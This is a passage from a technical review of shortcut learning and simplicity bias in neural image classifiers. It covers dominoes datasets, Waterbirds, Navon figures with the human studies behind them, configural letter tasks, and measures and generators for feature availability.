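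Teney and colleagues extended the design from two pictures to collages of four. With only two cues, a second model that avoids the digit must rely on the photograph. Four cues make the test harder because a method has to find several alternatives instead of one.

### One mismatched image in a hundred

Kirichenko and colleagues built three training sets in which the lower half of the image always matched the label and the top digit matched it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the images. They trained a ResNet-20 on each set and tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations of halves. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the lower half, and they reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination where the network did worst.

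At 100% correlation between the two halves, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three sets. This counts as failure only because the experimenters scored answers against the lower half. With two classes, an answer that doesn't match the lower half of a conflict image must match the top. The networks' answers followed the top half even when the lower half showed coats and dresses, which are much easier to tell apart than cars and trucks.

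When the two halves matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, the networks learned the lower half well. They did better on the conflict images, and better still with the digit blacked out, though the warning above about black squares applies to that last result. A 99% match leaves 500 exceptions in a set of 50,000 images.

The formula for the information in a cue helps to explain why even a few exceptions matter. With two equally common classes, the label carries 1 bit. A digit that matches the label in every image provides the whole bit, so the photograph adds no information. A digit that matches in 99% of images provides 0.92 bits, and one that matches in 95% provides 0.71. The network can get the small remainder only from the photograph, unless it memorises the exceptions one by one. A network that relies on the digit also keeps misclassifying the exceptions, so training continues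 to change its weights until it finds something else that predicts their labels.

Perfect confounding is therefore a special case, and its results don't carry over smoothly to near-perfect confounding. If a network relies completely on the digit when the confounding is 100%, that is poor evidence of what it would do with natural photographs, where exceptions are common. A few stray exceptions in a supposedly confounded set can also change the result, as they did with Langosco and colleagues' coins.

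Adding a few images in which the digit and the photograph disagree doesn't always remove the bias towards the simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) also trained on joined images, some of which disagreed in this way, and still observed the bias.

### Ignored or outweighed

Shah and colleagues describe their networks as completely invariant to the photograph. This describes what the networks rely on, and they might still encode the photograph but give it no weight in the last layer. Later researchers therefore examined the network's internal representations.

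Kirichenko and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the lower half of each image from the activations of the network's last convolutional layer. Like Hermann and Lampinen, they trained it on images in which the cues were uncorrelated. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the images used to train the original network, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained on the lower halves alone.

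At 100% correlation, the result depended on which dataset supplied the lower half of the image. The classifier was highly accurate on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, although the networks' own predictions had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so "outweighed" is the better description for these two sets. The classifier was not highly accurate on MNIST-CIFAR, the set from which the claim of complete invariance comes. Kirichenko and colleagues are right to say that their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, because Shah and colleagues measured only the networks' outputs.

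Kirichenko and colleagues found a clearer case of one feature outweighing another in Waterbirds, another set of joined images, made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied how often the background matched the bird, then tested with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
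|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| trained on grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The last column hardly changes. Even after training on perfectly confounded images, the network could recognise the birds when nothing in the background conflicted with them. But Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so the result shows only that training on confounded images did not erase what the network could already do. A network that started with random weights, as in their domino experiments, might not learn to recognise birds from such images.

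Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, its influential neurons line up early in training with a few directions that depend on the data and not on the number of neurons. For one family of datasets that no straight line can divide into classes, they also showed that the directions learned early are the only ones left at the end. This second result assumes that a four-neuron network behaves in a certain way, which they checked by experiment. The result suggests that if a simple cue is sufficient, longer training should make the other cue harder to recover.

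They tested this on a version of MNIST-CIFAR with all ten classes, which always paired digit i with photographs from class i. They trained a ResNet-18 from small initial weights for 256 passes through the data. At intervals, they recorded its last-layer activations on images that paired digits and photographs at random, and trained a simple classifier to predict the photograph's class from those activations.

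The classifier's accuracy rose quickly at first but never exceeded about 45%, compared with 10% for chance and around 90% for the same network trained on plain CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still readable with about 99% accuracy. So the last layer contained some information about the photographs, but much less than a network can extract from them.

Even the 45% does not necessarily mean that the network learned to use the photographs as a cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that filters learned for digits may represent a photograph better than random filters do. Hermann and Lampinen could also decode features from untrained networks, so a score above chance is weak evidence of learning.

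The results from later in training fit the theory in one version of the measurement. When the classifier had a light penalty on large weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between passes 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information had apparently become faint relative to the rest of the layer rather than disappearing. This also answers a possible objection to the original experiment, that Shah and colleagues stopped training too early because they stopped once the error measure was low enough. A network trained for longer does not go on to learn the photograph after it has learned the digit.

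The theory matches the experiment only loosely, since a ResNet-18 has far more than two layers. But the accuracy figures do not depend on the theory, and they show that "wholly ignored" is too strong a description of what the network encodes.

### When the digit gives only half the answer

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks use the photograph when the digit is not enough to determine the label. Du paired the digit 1 with both automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with both dogs and trucks. The labels came from the photographs, which gave four classes. The cues in this set are not perfectly confounded, because the digit narrows the label to two classes but does not determine which of the two is correct.

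Du also joined the pictures in another way, adding the digit to the photograph as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, so that the two covered the same positions. Networks still preferred the digit, so it is unlikely that they prefer digits only because these are in the top half when the pictures are stacked.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images used the digit first and the photograph second. When Du tested it on every combination of digit and photograph, it classified 99.73% of the images with a digit 1 as automobiles or cats, whatever the photograph showed. Its choice between those two classes depended on the photograph. It almost always classified a dog with a digit 1 as a cat, and usually classified a truck with a digit 1 as an automobile. Du compares this to a decision tree that considers the simplest feature first.

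The network used features in order of difficulty, easiest first, regardless of their role in the design. When Du reversed the design, pairing each kind of photograph with two digits and letting the digit determine the label, the network was 99.24% accurate and made almost no use of the photographs. A third type of picture, a black square with one white corner, ranked as less complex than the digits, and a network trained on all three used the corner first, then the digit, then the photograph.

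This changes how to interpret the finding of Shah and colleagues. In their dataset, the decision ends after the first step because the digit alone determines the label. The network will use the photographs when the digit does not fully determine the label, so it does not ignore them in general.

Du then tested how much of the unused information could be recovered. The network was 49.24% accurate on the freely combined images, about what one would expect if the digit misled it half of the time. Retraining only its last layer on such images, as Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, raised its accuracy to 68.12%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%.

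Du suggests that the intermediate layers may lose some information about the photographs when the simple cue is very strong. The choice of pairs offers a more specific explanation. Each digit accompanied one vehicle and one animal, so the network needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. It did that correctly for 96.83% of the test images, against 98.30% for the network trained on photographs. It never had to tell a cat from a dog or an automobile from a truck, because those classes came with different digits. Retraining thus failed to fully recover the information in the photographs that the training labels never required. Pairing a digit with two animals instead would make the network learn a different distinction, so the choice of pairs partly determines which information is missing in a later test.

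### Blocking the directions that carry the digit

The most direct evidence that a network can learn the photograph despite a perfectly predictive digit comes from Yunis, who used the images of Shah and colleagues but changed the training procedure. With ordinary training, a plain four-layer feed-forward network relied on the digit, as usual. When Yunis then exchanged the digits between the classes and kept the labels, the error rate rose to nearly 100%. Exchanging the photographs had no effect on the error rate.

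Yunis then trained the network again and again, each time taking away what it had used before. The method treats each layer's weights as a matrix and splits it into directions, ordered by how strongly the layer responds to them (a singular value decomposition). The steps are:

1. Train the network normally until it fits the training images.
2. In each layer except the last, find the three strongest directions and add them to a list.
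3. Reset the weights to new random values.
4. Train again on the same images, but remove the listed directions from the weights and from every update to them.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits, with little weight on the photograph. In later rounds, the network learned finer and finer detail in the digits, and eventually it relied more on the photographs. In late rounds, exchanging the photographs produced errors on more than 60% of images, compared with fewer than half when the digits were exchanged.

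The network fitted the training images in every round, but its error on new images grew as it relied more on the photograph, the harder cue. Avoiding the digit raises the error in this set because the digit predicts the label as well as the photograph does and is easier to recognize. Scimeca and colleagues produced a similar switch by making the leading cue uninformative, whereas Yunis removed the network's ability to detect it.

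The intervention is severe, blocking 147 of the 256 directions available to each hidden layer by the fiftieth round. A milder version, which treated all the weights as one long list of numbers instead of as matrices, did not make the network rely on the photographs. Neither did Muon, a recent training algorithm that gives more weight to less prominent directions. These failures support the original finding, since a network seems to need little of the digit to keep relying on it.

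Yunis also tested whether the middle layers held information about the photographs. A simple classifier applied to those layers told automobiles from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% for five from late rounds, where chance is 50%. Yunis takes the increase as a sign that the later networks had learned more about the photographs. This is weaker evidence than the test with exchanged halves, because the gain is only 4.2 points and the late figure varied by 3.9. The early figure is also hard to interpret because, as Yunis notes, the classifier was nearly as large as the original network. It may have worked out much of the answer itself instead of finding it in the layers.

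The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 networks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes using each group's combined activations. The classifier reached 30.4% accuracy with networks trained with blocked directions and 29.8% with networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the larger networks satisfied the restriction by relearning the same features in a rearranged form. If so, blocking a direction in the weights does not ensure that the cue is blocked, and a test on conflict images is needed to check.

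## Drawing large letters out of small letters

A digit and a photograph differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains a network's preference for the digit. In a Navon figure, which is a large letter made of copies of a small letter, such as an H made of small Es, both cues are letters and differ mainly in scale. The large letter is the *global* cue, because a viewer has to combine information from across the figure to read it. The small letter is the *local* cue, because any one copy is enough to identify it.

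### What Navon found in people

The figures are named after the psychologist David Navon, although R. A. Kinchla had suggested this type of figure three years earlier. In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) asked whether people take in the overall form of a scene before its details. Earlier studies had used pictures such as a man made of fruit, in which the whole and the parts could differ in complexity and familiarity. Navon removed that difference by using the same set of letters at both levels. Any large letter could be made of any small letter, so people couldn't guess one from the other.

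In the best-known experiment, 14 students saw each figure for 40 milliseconds in one of four positions, chosen at random, before a square of dots replaced it. For half of the session they reported whether the large letter was an H or an S, and for the other half they reported the small letters. The level they had to ignore showed the same letter, the other letter or a neutral rectangle.

| Letter to report | Neutral | Same letter | Conflicting letter |
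|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 462 ms | 471 ms | 477 ms |
| Small | 573 ms | 581 ms | 664 ms |

People reported the large letter at least 110 ms faster than the small one. When they reported the small letter, a conflicting large letter slowed them by 83 ms compared with a matching one, and all 14 students showed this effect. A conflicting small letter slowed reports of the large letter by only 6 ms, which was not statistically significant. Navon concluded that people can ignore the small letters but cannot skip the large one.

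In another of Navon's experiments, people identified a spoken letter while a figure flashed on a screen. A conflicting large letter slowed their answers, but conflicting small letters had no effect, and only three people noticed that the figures contained small letters. A small letter shown on its own interfered about as much as a large one, so size alone does not explain why the small letters in the figures had no effect.

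Navon called the spacing between the small letters "somewhat arbitrary", so a final experiment used patterns of nine squares with the same relative spacing at both levels. People who saw two patterns in succession detected 88% of global differences and 72% of local ones. When the patterns appeared together, the figures were 80% and 54%.

The size of the whole figure affected which level people identified faster. Kinchla and Wolfe (1979), in *The order of visual processing*, showed three students figures of five sizes, from about 5 degrees of visual angle to more than 20. The students pressed "yes" if a named letter appeared at either level. With the smallest figures, they took an average of 456 ms to find a large target and 565 ms to find a small one. With the largest figures, they took 567 ms to find a large target and 468 ms to find a small one. The two levels were about equally fast at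 6 to 9 degrees, and none of Navon's figures had been larger than 5.5 degrees. The sample was small, but all three students showed the same pattern. The experiment measured speed and not interference, so it challenges only part of Navon's conclusion.

Kinchla and Wolfe suggested that people first recognise forms of some intermediate size, then larger and smaller ones. Later experiments found that the large letter's advantage can shrink or reverse when the figure is made of a few widely spaced letters, and can disappear when people look directly at a spot where the small letters are easy to see. Navon defended the original account in *The forest revisited*, which used 150 ms exposures and a single small letter as a control for relative size. The large letter still had an advantage, though the effects were weaker. Psychologists still use the task. For example, Hung, Wang and Chen (2026), in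 *Global Precedence Persists in Dyslexia*, gave a version with Chinese characters to young people with and without dyslexia.

Navon's response times do not show which cue a person would learn from confounded examples. The students already knew the letters, and Navon told them which level to report, whereas a network trained on confounded figures gets no such instruction. A network that classifies by the large letter therefore has not been shown to match people's fast responses to large letters.

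### The machine version

Hermann and Lampinen built a Navon set alongside their coloured shapes. They drew every large letter of the alphabet out of every small one, at five positions, and rotated the two levels independently by −45 to 45 degrees. This gave 26 × 26 × 5 = 3,380 images, or 3,250 after they removed those with the same letter at both levels. The removal makes the levels slightly dependent, because a large A now rules out small As, but the large letter gives only 0.06 bits of information about the small one, too little to matter here.

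They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, each with 23 output classes, to classify either the large letter or the small one. In each training split, they held out three values of the letter the network was not classifying. They did not crop the images. Cropping is a common step in training, but it would have cut pieces off the large letter while leaving many small ones whole.

A simple classifier could identify both the large and the small letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. Accuracy fell in the later layers but stayed above chance. For an untrained ResNet-50, it was about 25% before the final averaging step and slightly lower after it. As with the coloured shapes, random filters preserve a good deal of information about both letters.

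Training made the letter the network had to name easier to decode and the other letter harder, although decoding accuracy for the other letter stayed above chance. Networks trained to name the small letter differed more from one another internally than networks trained to name the large letter, so experimenters who study small-letter networks have more reason to train several.

The large and small letters were uncorrelated in all of these experiments. The results show that each network could learn either level when the labels required it, but not which level it would use if both predicted the label.

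### Confounding the two levels

To make the figures perfectly confounded, an experimenter pairs each large letter with one small letter. Class 1 might be a large H made of small Es, and class 2 a large S made of small As. A large H made of small As is then a conflict image, because the large letter indicates class 1 and the small letters indicate class 2.

Pairing each large letter with only one small letter in Hermann and Lampinen's images would leave just 130 training images, from 26 pairs at five positions each. There would be 3,120 conflict images, excluding figures whose large and small letters are the same. A network might memorise 130 images without learning a rule that works for new ones. Drawing 125 versions of each pair, with new positions and rotations, would match the original total of 3,250 images.

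If the small letter always matches the large one, a network can learn to detect that letter at any size, and its output on a conflict image no longer shows which of two rules it learned. Mismatched pairs that use the same alphabet at both levels create another problem. If small Es go with class 1 and a large E goes with class 5, a filter that responds to an E at any size supports both classes, which penalises networks that recognise letters regardless of scale. It is safer to use one group of letters for the large level and another for the small level, then swap the groups in half of the runs. Each letter then appears equally often at both levels across all the runs, which preserves the balance that Navon wanted.

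The two levels can still differ greatly in difficulty, because a change to the drawing usually makes one letter easier to recognize and the other harder. The table lists the likely effects on a network, which an experimenter should confirm by training on each level alone.

| Change to the figure | Large letter | Small letter |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger small letters, same overall size | harder, because fewer letters trace the outline | easier, because each has more pixels |
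| Wider gaps between small letters | harder, because the outline breaks up | easier, because neighbours no longer merge |
| More small letters, same overall size | easier, because the outline is smoother | each copy is harder to read, but there are more copies |
| Lower image resolution | little change at first | harder, because the strokes blur |

Image resolution alone can determine the result. In an image 224 pixels high, a large letter 168 pixels tall with seven rows of small letters gives each row 24 pixels. If the experimenter shrinks the image to 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR photograph, each row has about 3.4 pixels and the small letters are illegible. A network would then probably classify the image by the large letter, and the experimenter could mistake this for a general preference for global form.

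The cues are also unequal because the small letter may appear 15 or 20 times in a figure, whereas the large letter appears once. Navon's balanced alphabet does not correct this. Covering half of the figure can destroy the large letter but leave many copies of the small one intact. A network may not even need to recognise the small letter, because rows of Os and rows of Ls differ in their mix of curves and straight lines, as two textures do.

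### Four letters on a grid

An experiment with a different kind of letter pattern did give networks both cues at once, and the networks relied more on the arrangement than on the individual letters. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, divided a 100 by 100 pixel image into a grid of 25 squares and put handwritten letters in four of them. The global cue is which squares the letters occupy, called their *configuration*. The letters do not form a larger letter.

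Jang and colleagues made three tasks of 24 classes each. In the local task, every class used the same four squares but a different set of letters, drawn from a pool of nine. In the configural task, every class used the letters L, R, N and M but placed them in different squares. In the combined task, each class had its own letters and its own configuration, so the two cues were perfectly confounded.

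The networks were first trained to recognise single letters, then trained on one of the three tasks for 25,000 rounds. In each round, a network received a pattern rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees or shrunk to as little as 40% of its size, and had to match it to one of four others, so chance accuracy was 25%. Training used between 4 and 20 of the classes, and the test used four classes left out of training.

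The networks learned the local and configural tasks well when trained on enough classes. After training on the combined task, they did much better on the configural test than on the local one. Four of the seven convolutional networks were recurrent, meaning they process an image in repeated cycles, but recurrence made no noticeable difference. A vision transformer favoured the configuration more strongly than a ResNet50 when both were pretrained on ImageNet.

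Replacing the letters with others left accuracy on the configural task unchanged, so the networks had not tied the arrangements to particular letters. Accuracy on the local task fell but stayed above chance. One of the nine replacement letters, L, was also in the original set, which may have helped a little.

The local task was also confounded, because a network could use an M's position relative to the other letters as well as the M itself. Networks trained on this task had some success on the configural one. This transfer largely disappeared when Jang and colleagues shuffled the letters' positions in training and testing, but the networks could still learn each task.

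They also looked for the source of the preference inside ResNet50. For each unit, they took the 20 images that activated it most and measured how consistently these came from a single class, on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = 1 − H / log₂ N

Here H is the entropy of the classes among the 20 images, and N is the number of classes (four). A unit scores 1 if all 20 images belong to one class and 0 if they are spread evenly across the classes. Early layers were more sensitive to the letters and later layers to the configuration.

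Several features of the design favour the configuration, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, a local cue. Shrinking an image to 40% reduces a 20-pixel letter to 8 pixels, which makes it hard to read, but the positions of the four letters on the grid remain visible. Each letter also appears in about 11 of the 24 local classes on average, so a network has to combine several letters to identify a class. A Navon figure repeats one small letter many times, and recognising any one copy is enough. The early training on single letters favoured the local cue instead, by giving the networks practice with it.

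Jang and colleagues held one cue constant and measured how well the network used the other, so they never showed it an image whose letters indicated one class and whose configuration indicated another. After the combined training, the network used configurations better than letters. It would therefore probably favor configurations when the two cues conflict, but the test didn't measure this directly.

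In a further experiment, networks trained on photographs of faces were better at recognising artificial faces that differed in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth than faces that differed in the features themselves. Networks trained on ImageNet showed no such advantage. Jang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks failed to capture global form even after training that required it. They suggest that the images, the training method or the range of transformations could explain why the results differ, but did not test these explanations against one another.

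### Recent tests of global form

Networks have also had difficulty with actual Navon figures. In *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a module designed to favour global form identified the large letter with 86.28% accuracy and the small letter with 56.42%. ResNet18 and InceptionV3 did worse on the large letter, and maps of their activity highlighted only the local features. The module's advantage is unsurprising given its purpose, but it shows that the figures contained enough information to identify the large letter.

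*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests 86 models, including vision transformers, on pairs of images that contain the same local patches arranged to depict different objects. A purely local strategy cannot succeed on this test, where chance is below 2%. *TopoPerception* (2025) tests vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on images designed to offer no local shortcut. Both designs measure whether a model can use global form at all. A Navon conflict image shows which level the model follows when it could use either, so a model could pass the other two tests and still follow the small letters.

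The choice of layer can also affect the result. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) measures sensitivity to global structure across the layers of vision transformers. In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, sensitivity was high in the middle layers and fell slightly in the last few. Transformers trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, kept more of this sensitivity than those trained with labels but still lost some near the end. A decoder applied only to the last layer could therefore underestimate how much a model encodes about the large letter.

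Other recent tests borrow from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Navon used a version with spoken letters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the task to study how features compete in vision-language models. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), mean accuracy across a range of models fell from 85.2% when the cues agreed to 56.7% when they conflicted. The drop shows strong interference, but a conflict between text and picture differs from one between a large letter and small letters. The models were also already trained, so their training data may have favoured one of the cues.

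## Setting and checking how hard each feature is

Two cues can predict every label equally well and still differ in how easily a network extracts them from the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease *availability*. An experimenter can set how well a cue predicts the label by counting labels, but its availability depends on the drawing, the network and the training procedure. Researchers disagree about how to measure availability.

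### Two cues of 27 pixels each

Giving both cues the same number of pixels does not make them equal either. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) used black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with two cues of 27 pixels each. The first cue was a scatter of pixels, spread evenly in class 1, gathered in the centre in class 2 and in the corner in class 3. The second was three nine-pixel symbols at random positions: one plus sign and two crosses for class 1, two plus signs and one cross for class 2, and three plus signs for class 3.

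They trained small feed-forward networks on 22,500 images that had both cues, only the symbols or only the scatter. The table gives the average accuracy on new images for a network with 100 hidden units. Chance accuracy is 33%.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols | Tested on scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.46% | 33.26% | 96.17% |
| Symbols only | 67.93% | 100% | 38.69% |
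| Scatter only | 79.18% | 33.48% | 99.25% |
| Both cues, 23% with the wrong scatter | 96.31% | 85.01% | 77.38% |

The network trained on both cues recognised the scatter but was at chance on the symbols, even though a network trained on the symbols alone made no errors on new images. If anything, the symbols were the more reliable cue, probably because a random scatter occasionally resembles one from another class.

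The cues differed most in speed. Networks needed an average of 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter and 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on the solution it can reach in fewer steps. When 23% of the images had the wrong scatter, the network learned to use both cues. Training took about 70 passes, yet the network still classified 85% of the symbol images correctly. Most of the 849 passes may therefore have gone into the last few percentage points of accuracy, so a ranking by speed can depend on how much accuracy the experimenter requires.

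Measuring each cue in isolation can also mislead, because each cue makes the other harder to detect. The accuracy of the network trained on symbols fell from 100% to 67.93% when the images also contained the matching scatter, and the accuracy of the network trained on the scatter fell from 99.25% to 79.18% when the images also contained symbols. A fairer test includes both cues in every image and randomly varies the one not being tested.

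### Four measures of difficulty

The measure that needs the least compute is how well a decoder can read each feature from an untrained network, since only the decoder has to be trained. In Trifeature, this decodability matched the later order of preference, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest using it to predict which features a model might use. But the score has a ceiling, so if a decoder reads both vivid colours and nearly identical ones perfectly, it cannot show which set is easier to learn. A linear decoder will also miss a feature that the next layer of the network could easily compute.

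A second measure is how fast and how accurately a network learns each feature when only that feature predicts the label. This comes closest to the real experiment because it uses the same network and training procedure. But speed and accuracy can disagree. In Wolnitza and Dellen's images, the symbols were the easier cue by final accuracy but by far the harder one by speed.

Shah and colleagues defined the simplicity of a feature exactly, as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible with that feature alone. They built features from single numbers to match this definition. In a *linear* feature, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate along the number line in k separate bands, which takes k − 1 cuts (four for a 5-slab feature, six for a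 7-slab feature). Nobody can count the cuts that separate photographs of automobiles and trucks, so the definition applies to the joined images only as an analogy.

The fourth measure is the size of the smallest network that can fit the labels. Scimeca and colleagues wanted to measure the Kolmogorov complexity of each cue, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the labelling. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on each cue and used the number of parameters in the smallest one that reached a training error below 1%.

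| Cue in DSprites | Parameters in the smallest network | Rank by ResNet20's answers | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

No network tested could fit the orientation labels, so the last figure is a lower limit. The scale also appears to be coarse, since the first three figures rise by a factor of just under four each time, about what doubling the channels in every layer would produce. Two cues that differ in difficulty by less than that factor could receive the same score.

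The last column comes from a different test in the same paper. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that already classified by a given cue, moved its weights a short distance in a random direction and trained it again on the diagonal images. They repeated this with larger moves until the network no longer went back to classifying by that cue. The largest distance from which it still did is the size of the cue's *basin of attraction*. Shape had a larger basin than size, although shape needed a larger network and ResNet20 relied on it less.

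They connect the two measures through an earlier theoretical bound on the probability that random weights encode a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants. The probability falls exponentially as complexity rises, so networks that use simple cues should be far more common among all possible weight settings. But training does not pick weights at random, and the reversal of shape and size shows that the link is only approximate.

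*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several more definitions, including low frequency and the number of dimensions a feature occupies. Paren expects most of them to be highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions. That is plausible for colour against shape, where the gap in difficulty is wide. But the artificial features in these experiments are carefully constructed, so the measures can diverge in two predictable ways.

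Making a feature larger or brighter can make it much faster to learn without changing the number of linear pieces, so the slab count would miss the most common difference between two drawn cues. The other case is *parity*, in which the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even. Listing the relevant bits describes the rule completely and takes only 20 bits for a 20-bit input. Yet gradient training learns parity very slowly, because typically no single bit is informative on its own. Parity is therefore simple when measured by description length but hard when measured by training speed.

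### When the easier cue is less reliable

An experimenter can estimate how much availability matters by making the easier cue less predictive and finding when the network stops relying on it. Hermann and Lampinen did this with lists of 32 binary values instead of images. The first 16 values encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other 16 encoded a hard feature based on XOR, the two-bit case of parity, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

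The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and the easy one in 50% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Feed-forward networks were trained on 256 examples, and their reliance on each feature was then measured with test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the networks relied on the hard one. When the easy feature matched the label in 80% of cases, they already relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still more reliable.

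If the two features make their errors independently, the best rule follows the 90% feature whenever they disagree, and a network that follows the 80% feature instead is up to ten percentage points less accurate. Decoders could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. They could still read the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some information about the individual bits but lost the combination that defines the hard feature.

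Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case in data with 50 numbers per example. One number was a noisy linear feature. In 10% of examples, its value fell in a narrow band around zero, where it gave no information about the label. A classifier using only this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half of them right, so the feature is 95% predictive. The other 49 numbers were 7-slab features, each 100% predictive.

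Without the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs and classified every test example correctly. When the linear feature was present, they relied only on it, and their test accuracy fell to about 94–95%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs.

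In Kirichenko and colleagues' joined images, by contrast, exceptions in 1% of the training set were enough for networks to learn the harder half. The kind of exception may explain the difference. A digit that clearly belongs to the other class contradicts the label, whereas a value near zero doesn't indicate either class. The harder cue is also more difficult to learn in some datasets than in others, and no general rule gives how much reliability a network will give up for an easier cue.

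### Why the first training steps favour the simple cue

Shah and colleagues also proved that a simple network shows this preference in one setting. Each example has d coordinates. The first separates the classes with one cut, the second separates them perfectly with two cuts, and the other coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and training changes only the weights into that layer.

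The theorem applies when the initial weights are small and random and there are enough training examples. After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the network almost certainly classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Its weights on the first coordinate are then roughly √d times larger than its weights on the second, which have hardly moved from their starting values. With 10,000 coordinates, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic terms. The result holds for very wide networks, and also when the classes are much closer together on the first coordinate than on the second.

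This may be because both classes average zero on the second coordinate, where one class sits at 0 and the other at both −1 and 1. Early updates respond mainly to differences between class averages, so they make little use of this coordinate. Once learning from the first coordinate has brought the errors close to zero, little remains to drive further learning.

### A generator with separate controls

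Slabs and XOR change the rule a network has to learn. Hermann and colleagues built a generator that can make one feature stronger without changing the rule. Each example has a label y of −1 or 1 and two hidden values, one for each feature. They call the more available feature the *shortcut* and the other the *core* feature. Within a class, each value follows a bell curve with a mean of y × μ and a spread of 1, and the two values may be correlated.

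The sign of a feature's value is its vote for a class. Predictivity, ρ, is the probability that this vote is correct, and the experimenter sets it by choosing the class mean:

μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. For a predictivity of 0.9, erf⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.906, and multiplying by √2 gives a class mean of about 1.28. A predictivity of 0.99 requires a mean of 2.33, and 0.999 requires 3.09. The generator can approach perfect predictivity but not reach it, because that would require an infinite mean.

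In their main experiments the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, so it indicated the wrong class in about one example in ten. These training sets were not perfectly confounded, and applying the results to sets that are requires extrapolation. To get perfect confounding from this generator, an experimenter can discard the exceptions or raise the mean. At a mean of 4, a feature indicates the wrong class about three times in 100,000, so a training set of 3,200 examples would usually contain no exceptions.

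The generator then turns the two values into the network's input:

1. Multiply each value by its *amplification*, α, and spread it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. A feature with a larger α accounts for more of the variation in the input.
2. If the feature should be harder to recover, pass the result through a random network with η layers. The number of layers is the feature's *nesting*. With η = 0 the feature stays in plain form.
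3. Add the two results together.

Hermann and colleagues varied the ratio of the shortcut's amplification to the other feature's, because only that ratio matters. The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore measured a network's bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. At a ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with network depth. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones, which stayed close to the ideal classifier. With equal amplification, networks relied more on a shallowly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

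### Circles and squares

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two hidden values on images of 224 by 224 pixels, the shortcut as a circle and the core feature as a square. Each value determined its shape's colour, and the shapes lay at random positions without overlapping. They controlled availability through the *pixel footprint*, the number of pixels that a shape covers. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered between one and five times as many.

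When the circle and the square both had a predictivity of 0.9, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle rose as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's footprint, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. Both cues here are colours of a plain object, so the difference in footprint is much easier to interpret than in a comparison between texture and shape, for example. The 27-pixel images show that matching footprints equalises two cues only if they are otherwise of the same kind.

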